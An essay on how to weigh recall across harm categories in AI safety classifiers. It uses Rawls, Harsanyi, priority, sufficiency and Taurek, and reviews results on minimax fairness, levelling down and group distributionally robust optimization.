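The philosopher John Rawls used nearly the same thought experiment to reach a different conclusion. In his "original position", people choose the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or interests. In the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) denies that they would assign themselves equal chances of being anyone, because nothing they know about their society supports those odds. He argues that they would protect their basic liberties first, and then accept inequalities only where these improve the prospects of the least advantaged. He calls this second requirement the difference principle.

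The reasoning resembles the maximin rule, which ranks options by their worst possible outcome. Rawls agrees that this is an unusual rule and names three conditions that make it plausible:

- The chooser has little or no reliable knowledge of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about anything above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that one can hardly accept.

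Safety systems meet these conditions unevenly. An operator can estimate how many insults the system misses and how they affect people, but cannot reliably estimate how often a missed weapons request leads to an attack. Mass death and the abuse of children are outcomes one can hardly accept, unlike a single insult. The second condition mostly fails, because users care a lot about getting answers to harmless questions. Rawls's conditions therefore support applying maximin to a few grave categories but give little reason to apply it to the whole list.

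Harsanyi thought that maximin was irrational in general. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull, badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the flight might crash, maximin requires taking the dull job, however small the risk and however good the Chicago job. Anyone who lived this way could never cross a street. In his view, following maximin amounts to treating the worst possibility as nearly certain, even if the chooser never thinks in probabilities. An operator who maximizes worst-category recall likewise acts as if every harmful item belonged to the weakest category.

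This objection applies to a rule for individual choice under uncertainty. Rawls later tried to separate that rule from his own principle, the maximin standard of fair distribution. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls 1974) calls them "two very different things" and defends the standard without relying on the rule. But Harsanyi also gives examples against the standard. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, and lets the other die. More generally, it lets the interests of the worst-off person override everyone else's, even when that person has almost nothing at stake and the others have a great deal.

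Rawls himself raises a version of this difficulty, saying it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off a billion dollars should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He compares it to a choice between two gambles. The first pays either 0 or n, and the second pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin always selects the second because its worst payoff, 1/n, is more than 0, even when n is a million and the guaranteed gain is a millionth.

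Suppose a classifier's traffic contains 1,000 weapons requests and a million harassing messages, and a new setting raises weapons recall from 80% to 80.1% while harassment recall falls from 95% to 81%. The system catches one more weapons request and misses 140,000 more harassing messages. Judged by worst-category recall, this is an improvement, because the lowest recall in any category has risen from 80% to 80.1%.

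Rawls answers that such cases do not arise where his principle applies. The difference principle governs the basic structure of a society, meaning its main political and economic institutions, and works together with equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity. In such a society, he argues, the better-off gain mostly in ways that also help the worst-off, and nobody can shift prospects between people in every possible combination. This may be a fair description of economies, but it fits classifiers poorly, because an operator can move thresholds in tiny steps and divide a false-positive budget among categories in almost any way.

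Rawls also replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and does not tell doctors how to treat patients. Harsanyi called this reply inept. He argued that if the two patients were replaced by several hundred thousand, the question would become how a country should divide its medical resources, and maximin would give the same unattractive answer. He asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change.

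Harsanyi is right that scale alone cannot settle whether the difference principle applies, but Rawls limits the principle by the kind of institution as well as its size. On that reading, a content filter is probably too minor for the principle to apply. Rawls allows that maximizing utility might have, at best, a subordinate role in "lesser questions of policy", if the effects of many small decisions are roughly independent and each person's gains and losses even out over time. The harm of having innocent questions blocked may even out in this way, but the harm of abuse does not, because the same people are targeted repeatedly.

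Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed less on practical matters than their language suggests. Rawls observes that if people in the original position were very averse to risk, maximizing average utility would give almost the same results as the difference principle. Harsanyi accepts maximin as a useful approximation in work on taxation because it does not need detailed comparisons of utility between people. Worst-category recall has a similar advantage for a safety team that cannot agree on severity weights. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that the remaining disagreement is moral and that decision theory cannot resolve it. Rawls's set-up models autonomy and reciprocity between separate people, while Harsanyi's models an impersonal concern for total utility.

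### Equal error rates, and what they can cost

Computer scientists who study fairness have mostly started from equality between demographic groups. The simplest version, demographic parity, requires a system to give a positive decision to the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject it for two reasons. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully among applicants in one group and carelessly in another, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay their loans at different rates, even a perfect predictor of repayment would fail.

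Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only the people who deserve the good outcome. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would repay, let Ŷ = 1 mean that the system approves the loan, and let A be the applicant's group. Equal opportunity requires

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1).

Each side of the equation is a true positive rate, or recall, so the system must have the same recall in both groups. A stricter condition, equalized odds, also requires equal false-positive rates. Hardt and colleagues show how to meet either condition without retraining the model, by adjusting its decisions separately for each group.

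Applying this idea to content moderation takes some care, because Y = 1 now means that an item is harmful, and catching it benefits someone other than its author, usually the target. Equal recall therefore expresses equal protection if A is the group that a post attacks. If A is the group that writes the posts, the good outcome is publication of a harmless post, and equal opportunity means equal false-positive rates. A platform can satisfy one of these conditions and badly violate the other.

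Hardt and colleagues also argue that their criterion improves incentives. A lender whose predictions are poor for one group loses money by meeting the criterion, and can recover it by collecting better data on that group. The argument is weaker for safety systems, because equalizing recall by catching fewer insults harms the people insulted but may not harm the operator.

Catching fewer insults for the sake of equality also seems perverse, and a formal result supports that intuition. Minimax fairness means choosing the model whose highest group error is as low as possible, which is Rawls's maximin applied to errors. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, point out that no group has a higher error under such a model than under one that equalizes errors. If a model gives every group the same error g, its highest group error is g, so the minimax model's highest group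 error can be no more than g. If any group has a strictly lower error under the minimax model, equalizing errors made that group worse off and no group better off.

The difference can be large. Using COMPAS, the data on US defendants and reoffending, Diana and colleagues trained one model of each kind, covering race and sex at once. The minimax model had group errors between about 0.295 and 0.325. Equalizing errors pushed every group to between 0.38 and 0.39, so even the group that had done worst was worse off. With data on bicycle rentals in Seoul, grouped by season, the only effect of requiring equality was to raise the errors for autumn and winter. (The COMPAS figures are for the same data that the models learned from, and they compare two particular algorithms, so the size of the gap says little about other systems. The proof does not depend on them.)

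The proof also works for recall under a false-positive budget. Among the settings the budget allows, one that maximizes worst-category recall has at least as much recall in every category as any setting that equalizes recall. The budget is necessary because the system could otherwise flag everything. Diana and colleagues make the same point about missed cases, then take up the more useful problem of minimizing overall error while keeping each group's error below a cap. On COMPAS, they capped each group's false-positive rate. When overall error was as low as possible, one group's rate was about 0.37. A cap of 0.05 for every group gave an overall error of 0.39, and a cap of zero raised it to 0.44.

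### Levelling down and levelling up

Philosophers call it levelling down when equality comes from making some people worse off and no one better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard fairness methods do this routinely. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers first reclassify some Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary scans. They stop when they decide that doing more of this would reduce accuracy too much. They can then close the remaining gap only by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer and helps no Black patients.

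Methods tend to produce this result because developers usually ask for equality together with the highest possible accuracy. A classifier is unsure about some people in every group, and changing its decisions about them reduces accuracy only slightly. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to change uncertain decisions in both groups, raising the lower recall and reducing the higher one. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on census data, with a slightly more flexible model than the default. Equalizing recall raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. Equalizing the true negative rate lowered it for women. An example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit also closed the gap by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. These losses don't appear in standard reports, which give only the difference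 between the groups.

These results do not show that the losses were avoidable, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge. To test that, they replaced equality with "minimum rate constraints", which require each group's selection rate, precision or recall to reach some minimum. A group's rate may fall only if that is necessary to help another group. They set a separate threshold for men and women in the census data and compared the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness:

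- When they enforced equal selection rates, the rate for men fell steadily as the gap closed.
- When they enforced a minimum rate, the rate for women rose until it reached that of men, and then both rose together.
- When they raised women only to the rate that the standard method gives them and left men alone, the model was more accurate than under the standard method, though a gap remained.

Achieving full equality by levelling up reduced accuracy more than achieving it the usual way. There is also less evidence for recall than for selection rates. The plots use training data because noise in the test data obscured the pattern. For recall, the set of best combinations had fewer than ten points, so Mittelstadt and colleagues plotted the true negative rate instead and reported that recall behaved similarly.

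They allow that levelling down can sometimes be justified. In 2004, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing all marriage licenses until a court had ruled on same-sex marriage, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Levelling down can also be fair when people compete for something scarce, as when a college cuts the budget of a favored men's team to fund women's sport. But they regard recall in cancer screening as a good that one patient can have without taking it from another, so reducing it for anyone harms that person and helps no one.

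When categories share a false-positive budget, a safety system may have to lower harassment recall to raise weapons recall, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what each side gains and loses. The objection to levelling down applies only when lowering recall in one category frees no budget for another. Suppose the system catches 95% of harassment with hardly any false flags, because abusive language is usually plain, but can catch only 80% of weapons requests with the entire budget. Under a maximin rule, the operator can leave this gap, but an equality rule would require letting another 15% of the harassment through for no benefit. This is a decisive reason not to make equal recall across categories a target, although large gaps are still worth investigating.

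### After the worst group, the second worst

Maximin needs a way to break ties, because many settings may share the same worst result and differ greatly everywhere else. In their work on minimax fairness, Diana and colleagues pick the tied model with the lowest overall error. Rawls, as Harsanyi describes his view, would instead compare how the second-worst-off person fares, then the third, and so on.

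*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applies Rawls's tie-break to classifiers. The rule first selects the models whose highest group error is as low as possible. Among those, it selects the models with the lowest second-highest group error, and so on down the list. No reduction in the third-highest error can justify any increase in the highest.

That makes the rule unstable when errors are estimates, which they always are. For example, one model might have errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three groups, and another might have errors of 0.5 + 2α, 0 and 0.5, where α is tiny. The rule selects the first model because its highest error, 0.5, is the lowest achievable. Suppose the developers slightly overestimate that minimum as 0.5 + α. They may then use each model half of the time, which gives errors of 0.5 + α, 0.25 and 0.25. This lowers the second-highest error from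 0.5 to 0.25, but an arbitrarily small mistake has raised the lowest error from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues define "approximately fair" differently to account for this, and prove that a model that meets their definition on a large enough sample also meets it on new data from the same source.

This rule would be hard to apply reliably to safety categories, because the estimate that matters most in the ordering would often come from a rare category and be the least certain. A rule that allows small losses in the worst category in return for large gains elsewhere is less sensitive to errors in that estimate, and both remaining moral views can provide such a rule.

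### Priority and sufficiency

The priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made prominent, gives more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is. Unlike egalitarians, its supporters do not object to inequality in itself, so they see nothing good in reducing it merely by making the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues summarize the view as favoring the maximization of a weighted sum of utility and accepting inequalities that increase the sum.

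Priority takes the mathematical form of a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly. An operator could give each category a penalty of 1/Rᵏ, where R is its recall, and choose the setting with the lowest total. The number k controls how much extra weight low recalls receive. With k = 1, the totals are 5.69 for A, 3.68 for B and 3.58 for C, so the operator would choose C. C remains the choice up to k = 5. At k = 6, B has the lowest total, 10.28 against 10.43 for C, because C's lowest recall, 0.75, now dominates its total. As k grows further, the rule becomes indistinguishable from maximizing worst-category recall. Priority therefore covers the whole range between the average and the minimum, but the theory does not specify a value for k.

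Strictly, the concave function should apply to how well off people are, which gives a different rule. Suppose welfare runs from 0 to 100 and its moral value is its square root. An insult takes one person from 100 to 99, and a grave assault takes another from 100 to 25. The assault is 75 times as bad as the insult in welfare and about 100 times as bad in moral value. The same insult counts about twice as much if the person starts at 25 instead of 100. On this version, giving priority to the worse off changes the severity weights but not the utilitarian formula. A category gets no extra weight for low recall unless the people it affects are badly off.

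Sufficiency, a view that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended in the 1980s, holds that what matters morally is that everyone has enough, and that inequalities above that level are acceptable. Floors on recall express this view directly, as do the minimum rates of Mittelstadt and colleagues, who say that mathematics cannot determine the minimum and that each use needs its own discussion of how much harm is acceptable.

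The standard objection is that any such floor is arbitrary. A floor of 0.70 separates recalls of 0.69 and 0.71, which hardly differ, and puts 0.69 in the same class as 0.10. A strict floor also has the billion-for-a-penny problem just below the threshold, since moving from 0.69 to 0.70 takes precedence over any change elsewhere. The problem is milder than under maximin because the precedence ends at 0.70, and checking the severity weight that each floor implies can reduce it further.

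### From people to harm categories

All of these theories concern people, so they apply to the people a category of harm affects, not to the category itself, which has no welfare and cannot complain of unfair treatment. Several factors affect how closely the category's recall tracks how those people fare.

The most obvious problem with applying a maximin rule to categories is that it ignores severity. Classifier C has its lowest recall, 75%, on harassment, so the rule would direct further effort there. C misses no weapons requests, but it misses a fifth of the self-harm items, where the victims may die. Rawls is concerned with the least advantaged people, and nothing in his argument implies that they are the people affected by the category that is hardest to classify.

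Exposure matters as well. Suppose a politician receives 200 threats a year and the system catches 95% of them. Ten reach her. A private citizen receives two messages of a kind that the system catches only 60% of the time, so on average fewer than one gets through. The politician belongs to the better-protected category and suffers more from the system's mistakes. What a person can expect to suffer depends on

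(harmful items aimed at them) × (1 − R) × (chance that a missed item does harm) × (severity),

and recall is only one of the four factors. The third differs greatly between categories. An insult does its harm when the target reads it, while most people who ask for weapons instructions will never build anything, and some could find the same instructions elsewhere.

A recall floor of 0.95 gives the potential victims of a category an equal chance of protection, but it does nothing for the one in twenty whose abuser the system misses. A sufficiency theorist who thinks that everyone is entitled to a life free from abuse cannot regard high recall as meeting that entitlement. Reporting channels, support for victims and quick removal after a complaint do more for the victims the system misses than another point of recall.

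The worst-category score also depends on how the policy divides its categories. Whoever wrote the policy can raise the score by merging categories, without helping anybody. Concern for the worst-off person doesn't raise this problem, because people are already separate and can't be merged.

The argument from people to categories still succeeds when the victims of a category form a distinct group who depend on the system and have few other defenses. Sexual material involving children is the clearest example. If a platform catches 60% of that material and 95% of spam, the affected children can object, through their advocates, that the platform has neglected them for the convenience of others. Threats against a small minority are similar, and in that case the category's victims and the demographic group are nearly the same people. The fairness measures then apply with little adjustment, because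 low recall in the category means low protection for those people.

Weapons requests are at the opposite extreme. Almost anyone could die in a chemical attack, so the risk is spread over the whole population, and Harsanyi's assumption that you have an equal chance of being anyone is nearly true. No group of potential victims can say that the platform sacrificed them to benefit another group. The case for high recall rests on the size of the expected harm, which a severity weight can express, and fairness adds little to that case.

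People whom the system wrongly blocks also have claims, but a table of recalls leaves them out. Some may be among the worst-off people the system deals with, such as someone who describes suicidal thoughts to a chatbot and receives a refusal, or an abused teenager whose post about the abuse is removed. A maximin theorist who compared people rather than categories would have to weigh their claims against those of the victims of missed content, and would sometimes side with the people who were blocked.

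The analogy with medicine is weakest here. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose to level up by accepting more false positives in disadvantaged groups and paying for the extra follow-up. In screening, a person who has an unnecessary scan belongs to the group that gains from the higher recall, and might well have accepted the trade-off in advance. In moderation, the people wrongly blocked and the people who benefit are often different. A chemistry student who loses an answer gains no more protection from weapons than everyone else does. That does not make the block wrong, but the operator owes the student a justification the student could accept, other than the need to raise recall in the weakest category.

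### Whether small harms add up

If people's claims matter most, an operator still has to decide whether many weak claims can outweigh a strong one. If a missed insult has a weight of 1 and a missed weapons request has a weight of 100, 101 missed insults are worse than one missed weapons request. Raising the weight of the weapons request to a million only raises the number of insults required, and large platforms handle enough messages for that number to be reached even when it is very large.

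Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, denied that suffering adds up in this way. If a thousand people each have a minor headache, nobody has a migraine, and nobody suffers the combined pain. He also denied that a rescuer who can save either one person or five others from the same fate must save the five merely because there are more of them. Readers often take him to hold also that everyone should have an equal and maximal chance of rescue, as if by a coin toss, but Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, argue that his actual position was weaker.

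In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) reconstructs Taurek's argument about whether to save the life of one stranger, X, or the arm of another, Y. The premises are that Y would be morally permitted to save his own arm and let X die, and that our duty cannot differ from Y's. Taurek concludes that we have no duty to save X's life in preference to Y's arm. Parfit asks whether some difference between Y and us could make the second premise false. An obvious candidate is that the arm belongs to Y. Morality may permit people to favor themselves at some cost to others, but a bystander has no such excuse. The operator of a safety system is a bystander to nearly everyone affected, except when it weighs its own revenue against their safety.

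Other critics accept part of Taurek's view. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants that one person's loss does not grow when other people suffer losses too, but holds that the additional losses must count for something. *Why the numbers should sometimes count* (1988) argues that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive. *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) tries to show that a person who ignores numbers will make inconsistent choices. For harms of the same kind and size, these critics have the stronger case. If a platform could catch either one threat or five similar threats against different people, deciding by coin toss would treat four of the five as if they were not there.

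It is harder to say what follows when the harms differ greatly in size. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes settling such conflicts by comparing individuals' complaints one at a time. In his example, Jones, a technician at a television station, is trapped under equipment and receiving painful electric shocks. Freeing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon holds that the station should free him however many viewers there are, because no viewer's complaint comes close to his. He does let numbers break a tie between complaints of equal weight, because a second person on one side could otherwise object that their presence had made no difference. A defender of Taurek can reject even that, since it assumes that an added person must break the tie.

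Scanlon's test implies that preventing ordinary insults, however many, would not justify leaving a child in an abuser's hands. Most people probably share that judgment, but under a severity-weighted average, enough insults would outweigh the abuse. Scanlon's test has two serious difficulties, however.

A series of small steps can connect a trivial harm to a grave one. It seems right to prevent ten injuries rather than one that is slightly more severe. If we apply that judgment repeatedly, from death down through paralysis, broken limbs and sprains to headaches, we conclude that some enormous number of headaches outweighs a death. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. Many philosophers prefer a compromise in which smaller harms add up only if each is serious enough to compare with the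 gravest one. A lost limb might count against a death, but a headache never would. This matches ordinary judgment well, but deciding which harms are serious enough is as hard as setting any severity weight.

The second difficulty, which matters more for safety systems, is risk. Suppose that one missed weapons request has a one-in-10,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 1,000 people in a country of 100 million. The expected toll is a tenth of a death per missed request, which is enormous, but each inhabitant's risk of death rises by only one in a billion. If people's complaints reflect their individual risks, nobody has a stronger complaint than the student who lost an afternoon's work to a false flag, and under Scanlon's method the operator should answer the request. If complaints instead reflect the full harm to whoever would eventually die, however unlikely that death is, the operator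 must refuse anything that could conceivably contribute to a killing, much as Harsanyi's traveler refuses to board a plane because it might crash.

Adding up small risks avoids both results. So among the gravest categories, refusing to aggregate supports strong protection where there are particular victims, as with child abuse material, but gives the wrong answer for weapons. An operator has reason to use a floor for child abuse material and a very high severity weight for weapons. The two methods may lead to similar settings over the range of tradeoffs possible with a real classifier.

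Taurek's point also depends on the small harms falling on different people. Headaches in fifty people do not add up to a migraine, but fifty abusive messages in a week can be catastrophic for the one teenager who receives them. Even Taurek does not object to adding up harms to the same person. Most classifiers score messages one at a time, and test sets count them the same way, so 45 missed insults count the same whether they reached 45 people or one. If test sets also recorded each message's target, an operator could find the worst-off targets directly and would have less need for categories as a proxy.

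## Experiments in training for the worst group

An operator can raise a weak category's recall without lowering its threshold by training a classifier that separates the category more cleanly from harmless content, which need not add false flags. Researchers have studied this kind of training since about 2019, mostly with photographs and pairs of sentences, so much of what follows applies to safety systems only by analogy.

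Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. For classifiers, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct label. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a category with 1% of the examples has about 1% of the influence. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

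### The objective and the algorithm

Let L₁ to Lₘ be a model's average losses on m groups. Group DRO looks for the model that makes

max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₘ)

as small as possible.

The name comes from another way to describe the same goal. Suppose the designer doesn't know how common each group will be after deployment. If the groups' shares are q₁ to qₘ, the expected loss is q₁L₁ + … + qₘLₘ, and a cautious designer wants this to be low even under the worst possible shares. This weighted average can't exceed the highest group loss, and it equals that loss when the worst group makes up all of the traffic. For example, if the losses are 0.2 for harassment, 0.4 for self-harm and 1.2 for weapons, an even mix gives an expected loss of 0.6, and the worst mix, 100% weapons, gives 1.2. Minimizing the expected loss under the worst mix is therefore the same as minimizing the highest group loss.

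*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies this reasoning to medical predictions, grouping patients by the combination of tests they have had. Each group's share of the training data reflects which tests doctors happened to order, and may change as medical practice does. The mix of requests a safety system receives can change faster.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an efficient algorithm for this. It gives every group a weight, and the weights sum to 1. Each step of training then goes as follows:

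1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose the three weights start out equal, η is 0.5 and the losses stay at 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.27, 0.29 and 0.44. After ten updates for each group, weapons has 98% of the weight. Normally the weapons loss would fall as the model concentrated on weapons, and other groups would regain weight once their losses were higher. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which selected only the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. Their algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. It needs a group label for every training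 example, but the finished model doesn't need group labels.

### The founding experiment

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks, each with a misleading shortcut.

| Data set | Task | Shortcut | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Is the bird a waterbird or a landbird? | Background of the photo | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 |
| CelebA | Is the person's hair blond or dark? | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 |
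| MultiNLI | Does one sentence imply the other, contradict it or neither? | Words such as "never" | Implied sentences with such a word: 1,521 of 206,175 |

Each combination of label and shortcut forms a group. A model that guesses hair color partly from gender does badly on blond men, but it does well on average because few of the men in the data are blond. A safety classifier that relies on abusive language would have the same problem with a politely worded weapons request.

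The researchers started from standard pretrained networks and compared the two objectives under several training settings. These are the test accuracies on CelebA, in percent:

| Settings | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
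| Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With early stopping, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by 63 points and lowered average accuracy by less than three. Worst-group accuracy also rose on Waterbirds (from 6.7% to 86.0%) and MultiNLI (from 66.0% to 77.7%), while average accuracy fell by 0.6 and 1.4 points, respectively. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy did not improve on CelebA and rose by less than one point on MultiNLI, but it still rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds.

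The 25.0% is a weak baseline, since ordinary training reached 41.1% when it ran for longer. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned both methods, worst-group accuracy in CelebA was 47.8% with ordinary training and 88.9% with group DRO. That gain is still large compared with the two-point drop in average accuracy.

### Why the gain depended on regularization

A large neural network can fit its training data perfectly. With standard settings, a network trained the ordinary way correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in even the worst group. Even the highest group loss was then close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing left to reduce. The network did poorly on blond men only in new photos, because it had partly memorized the blond men in its training data instead of learning to recognize blond hair on men in general.

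Regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues made the usual penalty on large parameters 1,000 times stronger, or stopped after one pass through the data instead of 50. A regularized model has to get some training examples wrong, and the objective determines which ones. With the strong penalty, the model from ordinary training got 40.4% of the worst group's training examples right, compared with 93.4% for the model trained with group DRO. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that a model that can't memorize the minority examples has to rely on features that really determine the label.

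Small groups remain easier to memorize than large ones. The regularized Waterbirds model was 15.4 points less accurate in testing than in training on the smallest group, but only 1.0 point less accurate on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training gives more weight to the small group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, performance on the larger groups fell too much.

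Even then, the benefit can disappear if training goes on too long. In *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) found that when group DRO was trained on Waterbirds, the gap between the smallest and largest groups widened sharply after ten passes through the data. A safety team that trains a large model on a few hundred weapons requests is likely to face the same problem. The training loss on those requests will look excellent regardless, so the team has to measure recall on requests it kept out of training.

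### Balancing the data

A much simpler approach is to make the groups equal in size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, did this either by discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest or by sampling from all groups equally often. On CelebA, the first method keeps only 5,548 of the 162,770 photos.

They also added CivilComments, a set of about 269,000 online comments that annotators labeled as toxic or not. Of the four data sets, it is the closest to content moderation. For group DRO, the groups depend on whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions an identity, such as being Muslim or gay. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

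| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Discarding examples | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Sampling groups equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

MultiNLI is the only dataset where group DRO is clearly better than balancing, and on toxic comments it is slightly worse. Discarding data was also about seven times faster per pass, and without strong regularization its mean fell by only 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO. Throwing away 97% of the photos helps because it removes the correlation between gender and hair color that made the shortcut work. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can reduce worst-group error for a type of linear classifier when the data contain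 many extreme values. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing helped little on MultiNLI because the negation shortcut applies to few examples there, so the lost data mattered more.

In the table, ordinary training reaches 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where Sagawa and colleagues had reached only 47.8%. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. The two studies differ in other details, but the wider search alone appears to have produced most of the gain that the earlier study attributed to group DRO. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A safety team with a limited budget for category labels should therefore first label the held-out set that it uses to choose between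 models.

Balancing corrects for differences in size but not in difficulty. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, created two artificial groups of equal size, one harder to learn than the other. Reweighting by size changes nothing in that case, but a version of group DRO still reduced the worst group's loss. Iris Content Guard's test categories were also similar in size but differed widely in recall. If its training categories were similar in size too, reweighting them by size would do little to improve recall on chemical weapons.

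One could instead choose unequal weights by hand. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, some fixed set of weights leads to the same model as group DRO. Neural networks don't have convex losses, and without convexity the result can fail. In a small counterexample, group DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0.

### Several weak groups instead of one

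The single worst group in the training data may not be the worst one in use. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, therefore rank the groups by accuracy after each pass through the data and give extra weight to several of the weakest. If r is a group's rank, starting at 0 for the worst, and C is a cutoff, the weight is

log₂(C + 2) / log₂(r + 2)

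for groups up to the cutoff, and 1 for the rest. With C = 10, the worst group gets a weight of 3.6, the next 2.3 and the third 1.8.

They tested this on predicting star ratings from reviews. Each group is one person's reviews, and the test uses only reviews by people who were absent from training. The table gives the percent accuracy for the worst-served reviewer, using the version of their method that did best on average.

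| Data | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Ranked weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12.0 | 8.0 | 18.7 |
| Yelp | 18.0 | 27.0 | 21.0 |
| IMDB | 15.0 | 10.8 | 25.0 |

Group DRO did worse than ordinary training on two of the three data sets. However, each Amazon reviewer has only 75 test reviews, so the figures in the Amazon row represent just nine, six and 14 correct predictions, each for one reviewer. Liu and colleagues got a more convincing result when they trained 16 candidate models and tried to predict which would serve the worst-off new reviewer best. On all three data sets, a score that combined many weak groups predicted this better than the accuracy of the single worst group. A team choosing between guard models could likewise look at the three or four weakest categories together.

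Group DRO protects only against new mixtures of the groups it was trained on, so it doesn't protect against a kind of attack that nobody had thought of when the team collected its data. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searched for the hardest plausible new conditions for a group DRO model that classifies colored handwritten digits, and found a much higher worst-case loss than standard benchmarks show.

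Phan and colleagues use another method that considers all groups. At each step, they look for a change to the model that helps the worst group without doing much damage to the others. The designer can also set a priority for every group, and training then aims for losses in inverse proportion to these priorities. A category with ten times the priority of another should end up with a tenth of its loss. This lets worst-group training account for severity, which plain group DRO does not do. Ramesh and colleagues offer a simpler control, a single parameter that moves the objective between the average and the worst case, but they leave open how to set it.

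### When the worst group cannot improve

A group can have a high loss because the model hasn't learned it yet or because its labels are partly arbitrary. Group DRO doesn't distinguish between these causes. Phan and colleagues warn that a few outliers or wrong labels can keep a group's loss high and prevent the model from fitting the other groups.

Suppose a policy covers veiled insults, on which annotators disagree. They labeled 30% of these messages as harmful, and nothing in the text distinguishes those from the rest. The best any classifier can do is give each message a score of 0.3, for an average loss of 0.61. On questions about weapons, the current loss is 0.50, and further training could reduce it to 0.10. Group DRO puts more and more weight on the insults because their loss is always the highest. The added weight can't reduce that loss, and improving on weapons wouldn't lower the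 worst-group loss that group DRO minimizes. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related situation, in which one data source receives a dominating weight and the usual methods for computing confidence intervals fail.

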